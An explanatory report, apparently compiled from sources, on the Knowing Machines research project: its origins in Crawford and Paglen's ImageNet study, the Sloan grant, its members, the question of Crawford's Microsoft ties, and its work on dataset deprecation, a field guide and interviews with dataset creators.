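# How the Knowing Machines research project began and is organized

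## What Knowing Machines studies and who leads it

Knowing Machines is a research project on training datasets, the collections of images, text and sound from which AI systems learn. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California (USC) who wrote the book *Atlas of AI*, leads it with Mike Ananny, also at USC, and Jason Schultz of New York University (NYU) School of Law. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, funds the project. Its members include communication scholars, lawyers, artists and journalists, and their work includes interview studies, legal guides and museum installations.

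### Training data and ground truth

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in a set of examples, called the training dataset, whereas older methods relied on rules written by a programmer. To build a program that tells apples from pears, someone might gather a thousand photographs of fruit and pay a few people to label each one "apple" or "pear". The program predicts a label for a photograph, compares it with the human label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly so that the next prediction is more likely to match. After many rounds, it can label photographs that weren't in the training dataset.

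The labels are the ground truth, the answers that the program treats as correct and that its predictions are scored against. Nothing in the process checks them against actual fruit. If a tired worker wrote "pear" under a quince, any other answer counts as a mistake. And because nobody provided a label for quinces, the program will classify every quince as an apple or a pear. A developer who tests it on more photographs from the same labellers may see a nearly perfect score and never notice these errors. They hardly matter with fruit, but they matter much more when the photographs show people and the labels name a job, a race or a mood.

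People don't label the biggest datasets by hand. LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains 5.8 billion pairs of images and texts, according to Knowing Machines' *Publications*. The texts come from the web, so the ground truth for each image is whatever text appeared with it there. In the first stage of training a chatbot's text model, the right answer is the next word.

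In Engelberg Center Live!'s *What Lives Inside Our Datasets?* (2023), the first episode of the project's podcast, Crawford argued for studying the data rather than the finished program. She compared training data to an alphabet, the material from which a model makes all its meaning. Her argument was partly historical. Early AI researchers tried to give computers expert knowledge, such as the structure of a sentence, but in the late 1970s and early 1980s a speech recognition group at IBM gave that up and relied on statistics from large amounts of text. From then on, anyone who wanted to know how a system would represent the world had to look at its examples, since no expert had written that down. Gaps in the data are evidence too, because, Crawford argued, a model cannot show a culture that hardly appears in its images.

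The argument has limits. A dataset shows what a model had the chance to learn, but two models trained on the same data can behave differently because developers choose each model's design and keep adjusting it afterwards. The largest AI companies also keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders have to rely on open collections such as LAION-5B. Open data is still one of the few parts of a system that outsiders can inspect directly.

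### The mission and the name

Knowing Machines describes its work as tracing "the histories, practices, and politics" of how people train machine learning systems to interpret the world.

"Histories" covers where a dataset came from and why it contains these examples and no others. Crawford's story about IBM is one example. In an early effort to predict English words, IBM researchers needed a great deal of text that sounded like conversation. They tried technical manuals and children's books, but these had too few words and the wrong tone. They ended up using text from a federal antitrust case against IBM because the company had enough of it. The case ran for more than a decade and called a thousand witnesses.

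"Practices" covers who collects, labels and cleans the data, and under what instructions and pressures. The tired worker with the quince belongs here, as do the project's interviews with 18 dataset creators.

"Politics" covers who decides what goes into a dataset and who lives with the result. Consent is the clearest example. In the podcast, Crawford described Have I Been Trained?, a website where artists can search LAION-5B for their work and opt it out. She said more than 1.5 billion images, about a quarter of the dataset, had been removed. Removing an image from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. She has kept to this theme since. Ahmed (2026) reported in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* that she told the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona, that the history of technology is also about "who has the power to set the rules".

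The project also promises tools and reading lists for other researchers in what its reading list calls critical dataset studies. Researchers in this field treat datasets as products of people and institutions, and study who made them, how, and to what effect.

The project's name has two meanings, which Crawford explained in the Engelberg Center Live! episode and traced to years of conversation with Ananny. It can refer to machines that supposedly know things, or to how people come to know these machines, question them and see what they lack. Crawford was sceptical about the first meaning. She said a text generator predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and is "not a knowledge model at all". That describes how such a system produces text, but leaves open how much it can do. The second meaning doesn't depend on whether machines know things, because even a machine that did would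 have learned them from somewhere, and people could still ask where.

### The formal structure and the members

Knowing Machines lists Crawford as lead principal investigator (PI), Ananny and Schultz as co-PIs, and Hannah Franklin as project manager. A PI is the researcher formally responsible for a funded project, and co-PIs share that responsibility.

Ananny is an associate professor of communication and journalism at USC's Annenberg School, where he studies the digital systems behind the news. In the podcast he repeatedly discussed what datasets leave out, and he compared the problem to gaps in telegraph coverage. Few stories came from places without a telegraph line in the 1800s, so people elsewhere assumed those places didn't matter, and nobody invested in them. He worries that language models repeat this pattern with whatever people have not written down.

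Schultz is a professor of clinical law. He directs NYU's Technology Law & Policy Clinic and co-directs the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy, the project's other main home. He studies how older bodies of law, such as intellectual property, privacy and civil rights, can adapt to new technology.

The project's team page lists 14 current members and six alumni. Its biographies date from about 2023. In them, Frances Corry is about to start as an assistant professor at the University of Pittsburgh that year, and Nicola Morrow is about to begin a 2023–2024 legal fellowship. The positions given below are therefore from that time, and the people who were students then have very likely moved on.

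| Field | Members | Alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and media research | Kate Crawford, Mike Ananny, Will Orr, Hamsini Sridharan (all USC) | Sarah Ciston, Edward Kang (USC); Frances Corry (USC doctorate, then University of Pennsylvania) |
| Law and policy | Jason Schultz, Jake Karr, Michael Weinberg (NYU); Melodi Dincer (privacy lawyer, Washington, D.C.) | Nicola Morrow, Talya Whyte (NYU Law) |
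| Art | Vladan Joler (University of Novi Sad); Jer Thorp (New York) | Annie Dorsen (theatre director) |
| Journalism and audio | Christo Buschek (programmer and data journalist, Engelberg Center fellow); Tamar Avishai (audio producer, Cleveland) | |
| Machine learning | Sasha Luccioni (Hugging Face, an AI company) | |
| Management | Hannah Franklin | |

Only one of the 14 is a research scientist at an AI company, though Buschek writes software and Orr has a master's degree in data analytics. That mix is sensible for a project on histories, practices and politics, but it probably means the group is better equipped to find out who made a dataset than to measure what a particular model learned from it.

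### Crawford's career

Crawford has tended to start research groups inside larger institutions. In a biography on her website in December 2025, she listed three that she co-founded: FATE, a group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics at Microsoft Research; the AI Now Institute at NYU; and Knowing Machines at USC.

Crawford joined Microsoft Research, the company's in-house research organization, before USC. She had been there for almost ten years when she spoke to Metter (2021) in *Q&A with Microsoft Research’s Kate Crawford on Her New Book*, which puts her arrival at around 2012. An earlier biography, the World Economic Forum's *Kate Crawford*, lists the posts she held alongside her Microsoft job before USC: a research professorship and a fellowship at NYU, a visiting professorship at MIT, and co-leadership of the Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, which the US National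 Science Foundation supported.

In 2016, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen began a two-year study of training datasets, mainly ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million images. They went through pictures by hand and catalogued them in enormous Excel sheets. Crawford told the podcast that this method works only up to a point, and that searching a dataset of five billion images requires software. For that reason, she set up a data lab for Knowing Machines with Buschek.

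USC hired Crawford to advance research on "the role of justice and power in socio-technical systems", according to USC Annenberg's announcement. The post has brought the project colleagues and, above all, doctoral students. Seven of the 20 people in the table worked or studied at USC. Crawford is also the first visiting chair of AI and Justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where, according to her 2025 biography, she co-leads an international working group on the foundations of machine learning. The Paris post helps to explain why she now calls Knowing Machines a "transatlantic" collaboration. In November 2026, her website also listed two fellowships for the year, at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany and at Amherst College, and a seat on the Spanish prime minister's AI council. It is less clear what these bring to the project beyond contacts and an audience.

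### The Microsoft post and the question of independence

It is unclear whether Crawford still works for Microsoft. Her December 2025 biography called her a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. By July 2026 she had removed the post from her website, and it was still missing on November 22. Other biographies still listed the post in 2026: MWC Barcelona's *Kate Crawford* in March, USC Annenberg's *Kate Crawford* in April, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Crawford* in June and Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Kate Crawford* in August.

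Institutions often reuse old biographies, so four repetitions of the same line prove little. Microsoft's own records are better evidence. Microsoft Research (2012) listed Crawford among the "Full time members" on its New York lab page, last changed on June 8, 2026, and its profile of her still gave the old title in September. However, that profile leaves out *Calculating Empires*, a prize-winning mural on the history of technology and power that she and Joler first exhibited in 2023, so Microsoft may not have updated it for some time. The sources show only that Crawford had the post until at least late 2025 and stopped claiming it during 2026. Her own page is the most recent source and the one she controls, so she has probably left, but none of the biographies says when.

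For most of the project's life, its leader drew a salary from a company that builds large AI systems. *Atlas of AI* and the project both criticize how that industry gets its data, which raises the question of whether the salary affects the criticism.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) argues that large technology companies use academic funding to look socially responsible, influence the universities they fund, steer the questions that individual scientists ask, and find receptive academics. The paper is about university funding, but companies could steer their own employees' research at least as effectively. They wouldn't need to give orders, since a researcher may simply find some topics more comfortable than others.

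The Truthdig opinion piece *The Farce of Microsoft's Anti-Racism and the Capture of Academia* criticizes Crawford by name. It says she promoted Microsoft's announcement that it would stop selling facial recognition to the police, which the piece calls a publicity stunt, and that she "almost entirely omits" Microsoft's own harmful operations from her work.

When Crawford talked to Metter for Microsoft's company blog, she bluntly criticised AI's energy use, low-paid labour and mass collection of data, and said that US regulation needed to catch up. But her examples of products and workplaces came from Amazon. She and Joler had mapped the life of its Echo speaker from mine to waste tip, and she had visited an Amazon warehouse for the book. Microsoft came up only as the employer of colleagues she admired. The interview shows that Microsoft would publish sharp criticism of AI in general, but not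 how it would have responded to sharp criticism of itself.

The podcast is a partial counterexample. In it, Crawford said that Microsoft's and Google's water consumption had risen by 30 to 40% in a year, and she described companies pushing generative AI into Word and PowerPoint while still searching for a use for it. These were passing remarks, but she made them in public while she held the job.

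Microsoft would presumably point to its research policy in response. Microsoft Research tells internship applicants that researchers in the New York lab have "the freedom to explore their scholarly interests" and an open publication policy. But that is recruitment text, and researchers who are free to publish could still be subtly steered away from ever taking up awkward topics.

The structure of Knowing Machines is its better protection against favoring Microsoft. The Sloan Foundation funds the project, and neither co-PI lists a post at a technology company, so anyone who wanted to spare Microsoft would have had to get past two other people with formal responsibility for the work. Crawford was not the only member with an industry salary. Luccioni worked for Hugging Face, which hosts many of the open models and datasets that researchers in this field study.

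## From a 2019 grant at New York University to a project at USC

The Knowing Machines website doesn't list a founding date. Work on its subject dates back to 2016, when Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen began studying image datasets. The Sloan Foundation funds the project, and in 2019 it gave NYU almost $2 million for research on training data. Only some of the steps between that grant and the USC-led project are documented.

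### "Excavating AI"

Crawford and Paglen looked at hundreds of image collections, from the facial recognition experiments of the early 1960s to sets with millions of pictures. They called their method an "archeology of datasets" in *Excavating AI*, an essay that the AI Now Institute at NYU published in September 2019. They divided a training set into three layers and looked for assumptions in each. The top layer is the taxonomy, or scheme of categories. The middle layer is the classes, such as "apple", and the bottom layer is the individual images with their labels.

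ImageNet was their main case. Its makers took their taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English words built at Princeton in the 1980s, and kept only the nouns. They then scraped pictures from the web and paid online workers to sort them, at an average of 50 images a minute. That works well enough for apples, but WordNet also has nouns for people, so ImageNet ended up with 2,833 subcategories of "person", including "loser", "kleptomaniac" and many racist slurs. It also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although someone's face doesn't show their academic rank.

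To show what a program would learn from this, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the person categories alone. They put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how it labeled them. The demonstration was somewhat artificial because most developers used ImageNet to recognize objects, and the annual competition that made it famous left out the person category, as Crawford and Paglen acknowledge in their essay.

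ImageNet's makers largely confirmed the criticism of the labels, though. According to a later Knowing Machines paper, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues' *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), ImageNet's makers judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories potentially offensive and found that only 158 of the rest described anything visible. That left about one category in 18. In 2019 they removed more than 600,000 images.

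Crawford and Paglen also made a bigger claim, that no technical fix can make a dataset neutral because deciding what a picture means is already political. This claim is harder to test. Removing the slurs clearly fixed a problem, but someone had to decide which words counted as offensive, which supports their argument.

### Michael Lyons's objection

Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions, as their worked example of the three layers. Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, had made it in 1996 with two psychologists, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objected that Crawford and Paglen had publicly displayed the women's faces without asking the women.

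The women had agreed to the use of their pictures in non-commercial scientific research. More than a hundred of the pictures were shown in *Training Humans*, the exhibition that accompanied the essay, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan from September 2019 to February 2020. Others appeared in January 2020 at an event for the fashion brand Prada at Maxim's, a Paris restaurant. Visitors and press photographers took pictures, which spread online. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a woman who by then had a public career, and Lyons spent days getting it taken down. One of the faces was also the icon of the essay's website, so people who shared the link unknowingly shared her face.

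The Fondazione Prada told Lyons in a letter that the use counted as non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to reconcile with tickets, a catalogue for sale and a party catered by a Michelin-starred chef. Crawford had told an interviewer that people who saw their own face, or one they knew, could have it removed. Lyons answered that consent has to come first. He is surely right, since the offer could help a woman in Japan only if she heard about an exhibition in Milan. Crawford and Paglen had redacted the faces in some of the essay's ImageNet pictures, so they knew of another way to present the images. That weakens a defense they could have made, that critics need to show what they are criticizing.

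Lyons also complained that the essay got JAFFE wrong. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognize emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's face and her feelings. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, explained that his group had wanted to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual cortex represents faces. Sixty Japanese women rated the pictures for each of six emotions. The researchers then checked whether pictures that were similar according to the model also looked similar to people. The experiment didn't require the women in the pictures to feel the emotions they posed, or even to pose them convincingly. Observers rated fear as the strongest emotion in only a quarter of the pictures in which the women tried to look afraid.

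Lyons is right about why he made JAFFE, but others later used it differently, and he helped them start. After the computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang heard him speak, the two worked together on a neural network that learned to classify the expressions, using the requested poses as ground truth. JAFFE later became a common benchmark for comparing programs. It is fair to question whether the posed grimaces used in that later research show anger. Lyons doubted that many of the engineers had thought much about the psychology of emotion. Crawford and Paglen were wrong to blame the makers for assumptions that, at most, later users made.

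In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021), Lyons says that he first wrote to the pair in November 2019 and that neither addressed his concerns. He says that in September 2021 Paglen called him a harasser and a phrenologist on Twitter and accused him of trying to shut down his publications.

By then the dispute had reached *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay in June 2021 and temporarily taken it down after Lyons complained. Its publisher, Springer Nature, investigated, and Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) was published that November. The editor-in-chief removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns" and cut the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The correction contains no apology, but it gives Lyons much of what he wanted on both points. The web version of the essay still has the sentence.

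### Data Genesis and the Sloan grant

During the study with Paglen, Crawford was building up research on training data at NYU. She co-founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*. Her co-founder was Meredith Whittaker. The institute held its first workshop on "Data Genesis" that year and later turned the idea into a programme, which it described in an undated notice, *Announcing AI Now's Data Genesis Program*.

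The programme would examine what kinds of information developers use as training data, who collects it and for what purpose, which parts of society it reflects or excludes, and how all this affects the finished systems. Researchers would archive and analyse the origins of important datasets, designers would turn the results into maps and other visualizations for communities, companies and policymakers, and the institute would bring together experts from different disciplines to build a field. Crawford and Whittaker would oversee the work and planned to hire a research lead, a researcher and a designer, among others. The Sloan Foundation funded the programme, but the notice doesn't give the amount.

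One grant in the foundation's database fits this description closely. The Sloan Foundation (2019) gave NYU $1,999,053, or about $666,000 a year over three years, to study "the genesis of data" behind AI systems and build a research community around it (grant G-2019-12481). Sloan listed Schultz as the investigator and named Whittaker and Crawford first among the people whose work it was supporting.

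Sloan's reasons for the grant were more practical than the concerns of "Excavating AI", in which Crawford and Paglen asked what a label assumes about a person. Sloan wanted to know how anyone can tell whether a system that scores better than another also works better, and whether its training data resembles the setting where people will use it. To answer that, researchers would have to examine benchmarks as well as training datasets. Both Sloan's questions and those in "Excavating AI" require someone to find out where a dataset came from and what people have done with it since.

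For the grant, the team promised papers for academic and general readers, visualizations of where particular datasets came from and how people used them, and workshops for researchers in the field. These closely match the three components of Data Genesis. The funder and the programme's two leaders are also the same, so this grant very probably paid for Data Genesis, although AI Now gave no grant number.

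### The move to USC and the paper on zombie datasets

Crawford joined USC in March 2021 as a research professor of communication and science and technology studies. USC Annenberg's announcement mentioned *Training Humans* and a prize for "Excavating AI", but not Sloan or a new project on datasets. Schultz stayed at NYU. Sloan had made the grant to NYU, with Schultz as investigator, so Crawford could change universities without moving the grant. This may be how the project came to be based at two universities, though that is an inference from the names and dates.

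The earliest publication on the project's own list followed within months. Luccioni (2021) submitted the first version of *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, then titled *The Problem of Zombie Datasets*, to a preprint server in October 2021, and it appeared in November. In it, Corry and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when people keep using a dataset after its makers deprecate it, meaning that they formally withdraw it from use.

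The question came out of "Excavating AI". In January 2019, 1.2 million of ImageNet's pictures of people went offline. Duke University later took down surveillance footage of its students, and Microsoft removed a huge collection of faces. Crawford and Paglen thought these removals achieved less than they seemed to, because other people already had copies. Researchers who wanted to trace a flaw in a working system also could no longer see the data behind it. Crawford and Paglen had backed up ImageNet before most of the deletions. They left it to "further work" to find a way for researchers to study such datasets without repeating the harm.

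The final version of the zombie paper appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In it, Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets whose makers had withdrawn all or part of them. The clearest case is Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of them not celebrities. Microsoft deleted it in 2019 after a critical investigation and told the *Financial Times* that the "research challenge is over". Within two months somebody had uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers.

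Of the six groups of makers, only those behind Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Even then, two popular datasets based on it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed in use. These cases show that deleting a download page is not enough to withdraw a dataset, but six controversial examples can't show how common the problem is.

Using a zombie dataset can also be a legal risk. Google, Microsoft and Amazon faced legal consequences for using IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, according to the project's manual, *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025). In a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Ever had to delete some users' pictures and the models it had developed with them.

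Luccioni and colleagues proposed a framework built around a deprecation report, which a dataset's makers would write under six headings:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and its likely effects
- a plan for carrying it out, including how to limit further use and which derived datasets it affects
- a way for users to appeal
- a timeline
- rules on who may still see the data afterwards
- a publication check, in which conferences require authors to confirm that they haven't used deprecated datasets

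They filled in the form for an invented dataset, FaceFeels, of six million scraped faces for training emotion detectors. The imaginary lab emails the people who downloaded it and takes it offline after 30 days. Users have 30 days to appeal and get an answer within 15. The lab keeps one complete copy, which approved researchers may use to audit the dataset's effects but not to train facial recognition or emotion detection. This answers the question that "Excavating AI" left open.

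The report needs to remain available after the data is gone, so the paper recommends giving every dataset a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for journal articles. The old reference would then lead to the report. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI. The paper also recommends that a major conference or professional body run a central repository where researchers could check a dataset's status before using it.

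The proposal is sensible, but it relies on people who may have little reason to cooperate. A company that has quietly deleted an embarrassing dataset gains little by listing the harm the dataset did, and Luccioni and colleagues concede that fear of liability may limit what makers disclose. The publication check is stronger because researchers need to publish, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't affect a company that trains a product on a private copy and publishes nothing. They did find one legal means of enforcement, since US regulators can generally hold a company to a public promise to follow the framework.

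The author list is an early record of the new team. It includes the project's three leaders along with Corry, Luccioni and Hamsini Sridharan. Four of the six were at USC. All six are on the Knowing Machines team page, while Paglen and Whittaker are on neither list. Neither first author was a project leader, as Corry was first on the preprint and Luccioni on the final paper. The subject suited Corry, who had also written about how the social network Friendster shut down.

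Crawford listed both her USC and Microsoft affiliations on the paper. The paper is better evidence of her independence than her passing remarks on the podcast, because it criticizes a specific failure by her employer in a formal publication. But outside investigators and the *Financial Times* had already exposed that failure in 2019.

### Whether the 2019 grant paid for Knowing Machines

In the FAccT paper, Luccioni and colleagues thanked Sloan for funding "the Knowing Machines project" but didn't give a grant number, so the project had its name and Sloan's support by mid-2022. Knowing Machines names Sloan as its only sponsor but doesn't mention the 2019 grant. NYU's page about the project, Engelberg Center's *Knowing Machines*, gives neither a grant nor a start date. Sloan's description of the 2019 grant doesn't mention Knowing Machines either, though the name may not have existed yet.

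The evidence connecting the 2019 grant to Knowing Machines is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both have the same funder and subject, and both involve Crawford, Schultz and NYU. Much of the work promised in the grant is also listed on the Knowing Machines website.

| Promised in the 2019 grant | Later work by Knowing Machines |
|---|---|
| Papers for academic readers | The dataset deprecation paper; a law review article by Schultz on facial recognition |
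| Papers for general readers | A guide to working with datasets; an explainer on generative AI and the law |
| Visualizations of particular datasets' origins and uses | *Models All the Way Down*, a visual story about LAION-5B; essays made with SeeSet, a tool for examining datasets |
| Workshops for a research community | No workshops listed; a public reading list and interviews with dataset creators |

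The absence of workshops from the list proves little, because the list mainly covers things that people can read or see. The project also added much that the grant description doesn't mention, including work involving court briefs, newsrooms and a mural covering 500 years of technology. Some of these additions may reflect the arrival of ChatGPT and image generators, which nobody could have budgeted for in a 2019 study of datasets.

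The dates are the main difficulty. A three-year grant from 2019 would have ended in 2022, but the podcast still credited Sloan in 2023, and LAION-5B only came out in 2022. Most likely, the 2019 grant paid for the project's early work, and then either NYU got longer to spend the money or Sloan provided more, perhaps through a separate grant to USC. A grant number in any of the later papers would settle this.

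Whittaker's absence from Knowing Machines is also unexplained. She co-led Data Genesis, and Sloan named her before Crawford and Schultz, but Knowing Machines does not list her as a member or alumna. She may have left before the name changed. If so, Knowing Machines is better understood as a successor to Data Genesis, with a largely new team, than as the same programme at another university.

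## The USC researchers: a guide to datasets and interviews with the people who make them

At USC, professors direct the project's research and doctoral students do much of the writing. The project's *Critical Dataset Studies Reading List*, for instance, credits three USC students (Corry, Edward Kang and Hamsini Sridharan) ahead of Luccioni, Ananny and Crawford. The list sorts mostly academic work by topic so newcomers can follow one interest at a time. Knowing Machines calls it "a living resource" and invites readers to suggest additions.

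Two longer pieces of work came out of the same arrangement. Sarah Ciston wrote a guide for people who use datasets, and Will Orr and Crawford interviewed people who make them.

### A field guide built in a spreadsheet

The project published *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* in February 2023, and the guide appeared on a preprint server in January 2025. Ciston, whom Knowing Machines now lists as an alum, had also made an online *Intersectional AI Toolkit*. Intersectionality, an idea from Black feminism and legal scholarship, holds that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face problems that researchers miss when they study each group alone. The guide applies this idea to data by advising users to start with the people a system is likely to affect most.

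Other members from both universities helped. Ananny and Crawford edited the text, Orr proofread it, Michael Weinberg at NYU managed the production, and Vladan Joler designed it with Olivia Solis. They built it in a spreadsheet to comment on how much of dataset making happens in spreadsheets.

The guide is for people who work with datasets they didn't make. It opens with three hypothetical users: an engineer who wants a camera system to track birds, a journalist studying Costa Rican households through social media, and a researcher who finds handwritten census cards from 1939. It then follows a dataset through three stages. Under "origins", users ask who made and paid for the dataset, who labeled it, and whether the people in it agreed. "Usage" covers what they change when they clean the data and whom the result could harm. "Stewardship" covers sharing, updating and eventually retiring the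 dataset, and draws on the project's paper on deprecation.

One of the guide's questions is what assumptions users make while they clean the data. Suppose there are 1,000 census cards, half of them for women, and 200 have nothing under "occupation". Many programs can't handle a blank, so the obvious step is to delete those cards. But if 180 of the 200 belong to women, that leaves 480 men and 320 women, and the women's share drops from half to 40%. Writing "none" in the blanks keeps everyone, but it may record a seamstress as having no work when the clerk never asked her. The guide suggests checking whether the blanks cluster in one group, asking people who know the material, and running the analysis several ways to compare the results. The user should then record the choice in a datasheet, a document on what a dataset contains and how people made it, because the next user may otherwise mistake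 a guess for a fact.

The guide isn't hostile to machine learning. One of its examples is the group Mnemonic's investigation of war crimes in Syria. Mnemonic had too few pictures of cluster munitions to train a program to spot them, so another group, VFRAME, generated 10,000 artificial images of the weapon. The investigators used these to search 350,000 hours of video.

The guide is strict about consent, though. If people's consent doesn't cover the new use, the user has to find another dataset, and "just don't build it" is always a respectable choice. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every dataset scraped from the web, including those used to train today's chatbots. The guide is much vaguer about most other flaws and often advises users to proceed "with caution, if at all". That advice is honest, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose between two flawed datasets.

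### Eighteen people who made datasets

Users of the guide will soon want to know how a dataset came about, but makers seldom document this in detail. Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed dataset makers about it for *The social construction of datasets*. Orr had studied sociology in Australia before starting a doctorate at USC in 2021. The study began as Orr's internship at Microsoft Research and continued at Knowing Machines, with funding from both Microsoft and Sloan.

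The researchers looked for the most cited recent datasets and for those behind large commercial models such as GPT-3, then emailed the makers. They also used personal contacts and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 47 people they contacted, 18 agreed to talk, without pay, between July and September 2022. The interviews lasted 40 to 90 minutes, with an average of about an hour. Two-thirds were with people in the United States, and the rest were with people in Britain, elsewhere in Europe, and Australia.

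Twelve of the 18 interviewees were working at universities when they made their datasets, four at nonprofits and only two at companies. Company staff were generally reluctant to take part, and the interviewers' own ties to Microsoft evidently didn't persuade many of them. In Engelberg Center Live!'s *Dataset Creators*, an episode of the project's podcast, Crawford explained that researchers at big technology companies often aren't free to talk about how they build large datasets.

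Knowing Machines uses "dataset creator" to mean someone who designs and compiles a dataset and decides when to release it, usually an author on the paper about it. The definition excludes people who label the data, so the researchers would not have interviewed a tired worker who labeled a quince "pear".

### Scale, resources, shortcuts and accountability

Orr and Crawford sorted what they heard into four themes, all of which came up in every interview.

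Dataset makers usually started by aiming for scale. Julian McAuley, who made a dataset of Amazon product reviews, said he simply wondered how big a collection he could get. There are good reasons for this. Robin Jia, a USC computer scientist who worked on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, told the podcast that neural networks learn poorly from a few examples but can learn to answer questions quite well from 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. The drawback is that nobody knows what is in the data. One of the creators of C4, a huge collection of web text made at Google, said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit", especially by hand.

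The clearest example of limited resources is IKEA Assembly, a set of videos of people putting furniture together. Stephen Gould's team filmed in five different settings so that a program couldn't predict the action from the room. But the actors were mostly computer science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. The team wanted a better balance but didn't have enough time or money to achieve it.

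In *Building Better Datasets*, their second paper from the interviews, Orr and Crawford (2024) say that this imbalance had material consequences, because an off-the-shelf program for detecting body posture did worse on the women in the videos than on the men. But the program had learned from other people's data, so the result is evidence about those older datasets rather than IKEA Assembly. The IKEA Assembly team suspected that the older datasets lacked variety in clothing, such as the headscarves that some Iranian participants wore. IKEA Assembly could still pass a similar problem on to programs that learn from it.

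Several creators published their datasets to help researchers who lack a big company's resources, but companies have also been keen to use them. People at Amazon send McAuley questions about his dataset of Amazon reviews. He thinks they use his copy while they wait for official permission to use the company's own data.

C4 is again the best example of a shortcut. Its makers wanted to remove pornography without having to define it, so they took a public list of obscene words and applied it unchanged. One of them said that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset, but using it unchanged put in the beliefs of whoever wrote it. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ people and of writing in minority dialects of English. The same C4 creator called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for the purpose. The team had accepted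 it partly because standard benchmarks contain little about sex, so the gaps probably wouldn't hurt the model's scores.

The creators were most uneasy about accountability. The makers of YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr, relied on the Creative Commons licenses that users had attached to their pictures, although creators recognized that people who upload pictures rarely know about this use, let alone agree to it. Other researchers used the collection to build MegaFace, a facial recognition dataset that companies and police forces adopted. A YFCC100M creator admitted that the team had dealt with privacy "only" as a legal matter, partly because nobody had expected the dataset to be so successful.

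Dataset creators pass responsibility up to their lawyers and down to their users, which Orr and Crawford describe as "accountability distancing". Creators can reasonably hold users responsible for how a dataset is used, since they can write terms of use but have no practical way to enforce them. They have less of an excuse for the contents, because any model trained on the dataset will reflect what they put in.

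### Seven recommendations

In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford collected the creators' advice under seven headings:

- Diversify the data and audit it. Gould advised makers to break the data down in several ways and report honestly what they find.
- Aim for quality, and look at the data by hand. The makers of WorldStrat, a set of satellite images, found black bars in some pictures this way and traced them to mismatched coordinates.
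- Start early and expect to redo things, because the first version is almost never the final one.
- Document everything, including the flaws. The WorldStrat team published the code that generates its dataset, so it could fix an error and run the code again.
- Design for particular users and try to prevent misuse. Julien Cornebise, of the WorldStrat team, had earlier worked on satellite images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur. His team never released them, for fear that an armed group would use them to find targets.
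- Treat privacy and consent as more than legal questions. Programs that collect web pages should at least obey sites that ask them to stay away.
- Make the dataset the research needs and don't settle for whatever is already online.

Much of this advice comes from people who hadn't managed to follow it themselves, most obviously Gould. Another creator, Amir Zamir, urged makers to state their datasets' limitations but warned that reviewers would copy the list into a rejection. Some of the advice also conflicts. The makers of WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, wrote a program to throw out easy questions. When a question has the wrong answer attached, that answer is very hard to predict, so the program tended to keep the mistakes. Orr and Crawford left it to later work to test whether datasets improve when makers follow the recommendations.

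The researchers also acknowledge the limits of their sample. It favors famous datasets, everyone in it worked in a Western country, and it covers very little commercial data. They approached some people because those people had shown a public interest in responsible practice, so the 18 interviewees were probably more thoughtful about these problems than most.

The interviews ended two months before ChatGPT came out. When Orr later talked again to Jia and to Chandra Bhagavatula, one of WinoGrande's makers, for the podcast, new worries came up. Some of the online workers whom researchers pay to write examples had started using ChatGPT to write them. A chatbot's long answer is also hard to score, because there's no single correct answer to compare it with.

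### A second set of interviews

A separate group soon ran a similar study. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had tried to make a dataset that was fair in some sense. They contacted 204 people to recruit them, held the interviews between November 2023 and March 2024, and gave each participant a $75 gift card. The sample was larger than Orr and Crawford's but only a little broader. Nineteen participants were in North America, and only one each in West Africa, South Asia and Latin America. Sony paid for the study and employed several of its researchers, but only four participants worked in industry. Neither study, then, provides much evidence about how companies build their private datasets.

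Many of the complaints were the same in both studies. Participants lacked money at every stage, and one called data a "second-class citizen" in machine learning research. Another described quality filters that threw out African American English, much as C4's word list had. This overlap makes it less likely that Orr and Crawford happened to find 18 frustrated people. But the two studies aren't fully independent, since Zhao and colleagues cite the earlier one and began their analysis with themes from published research.

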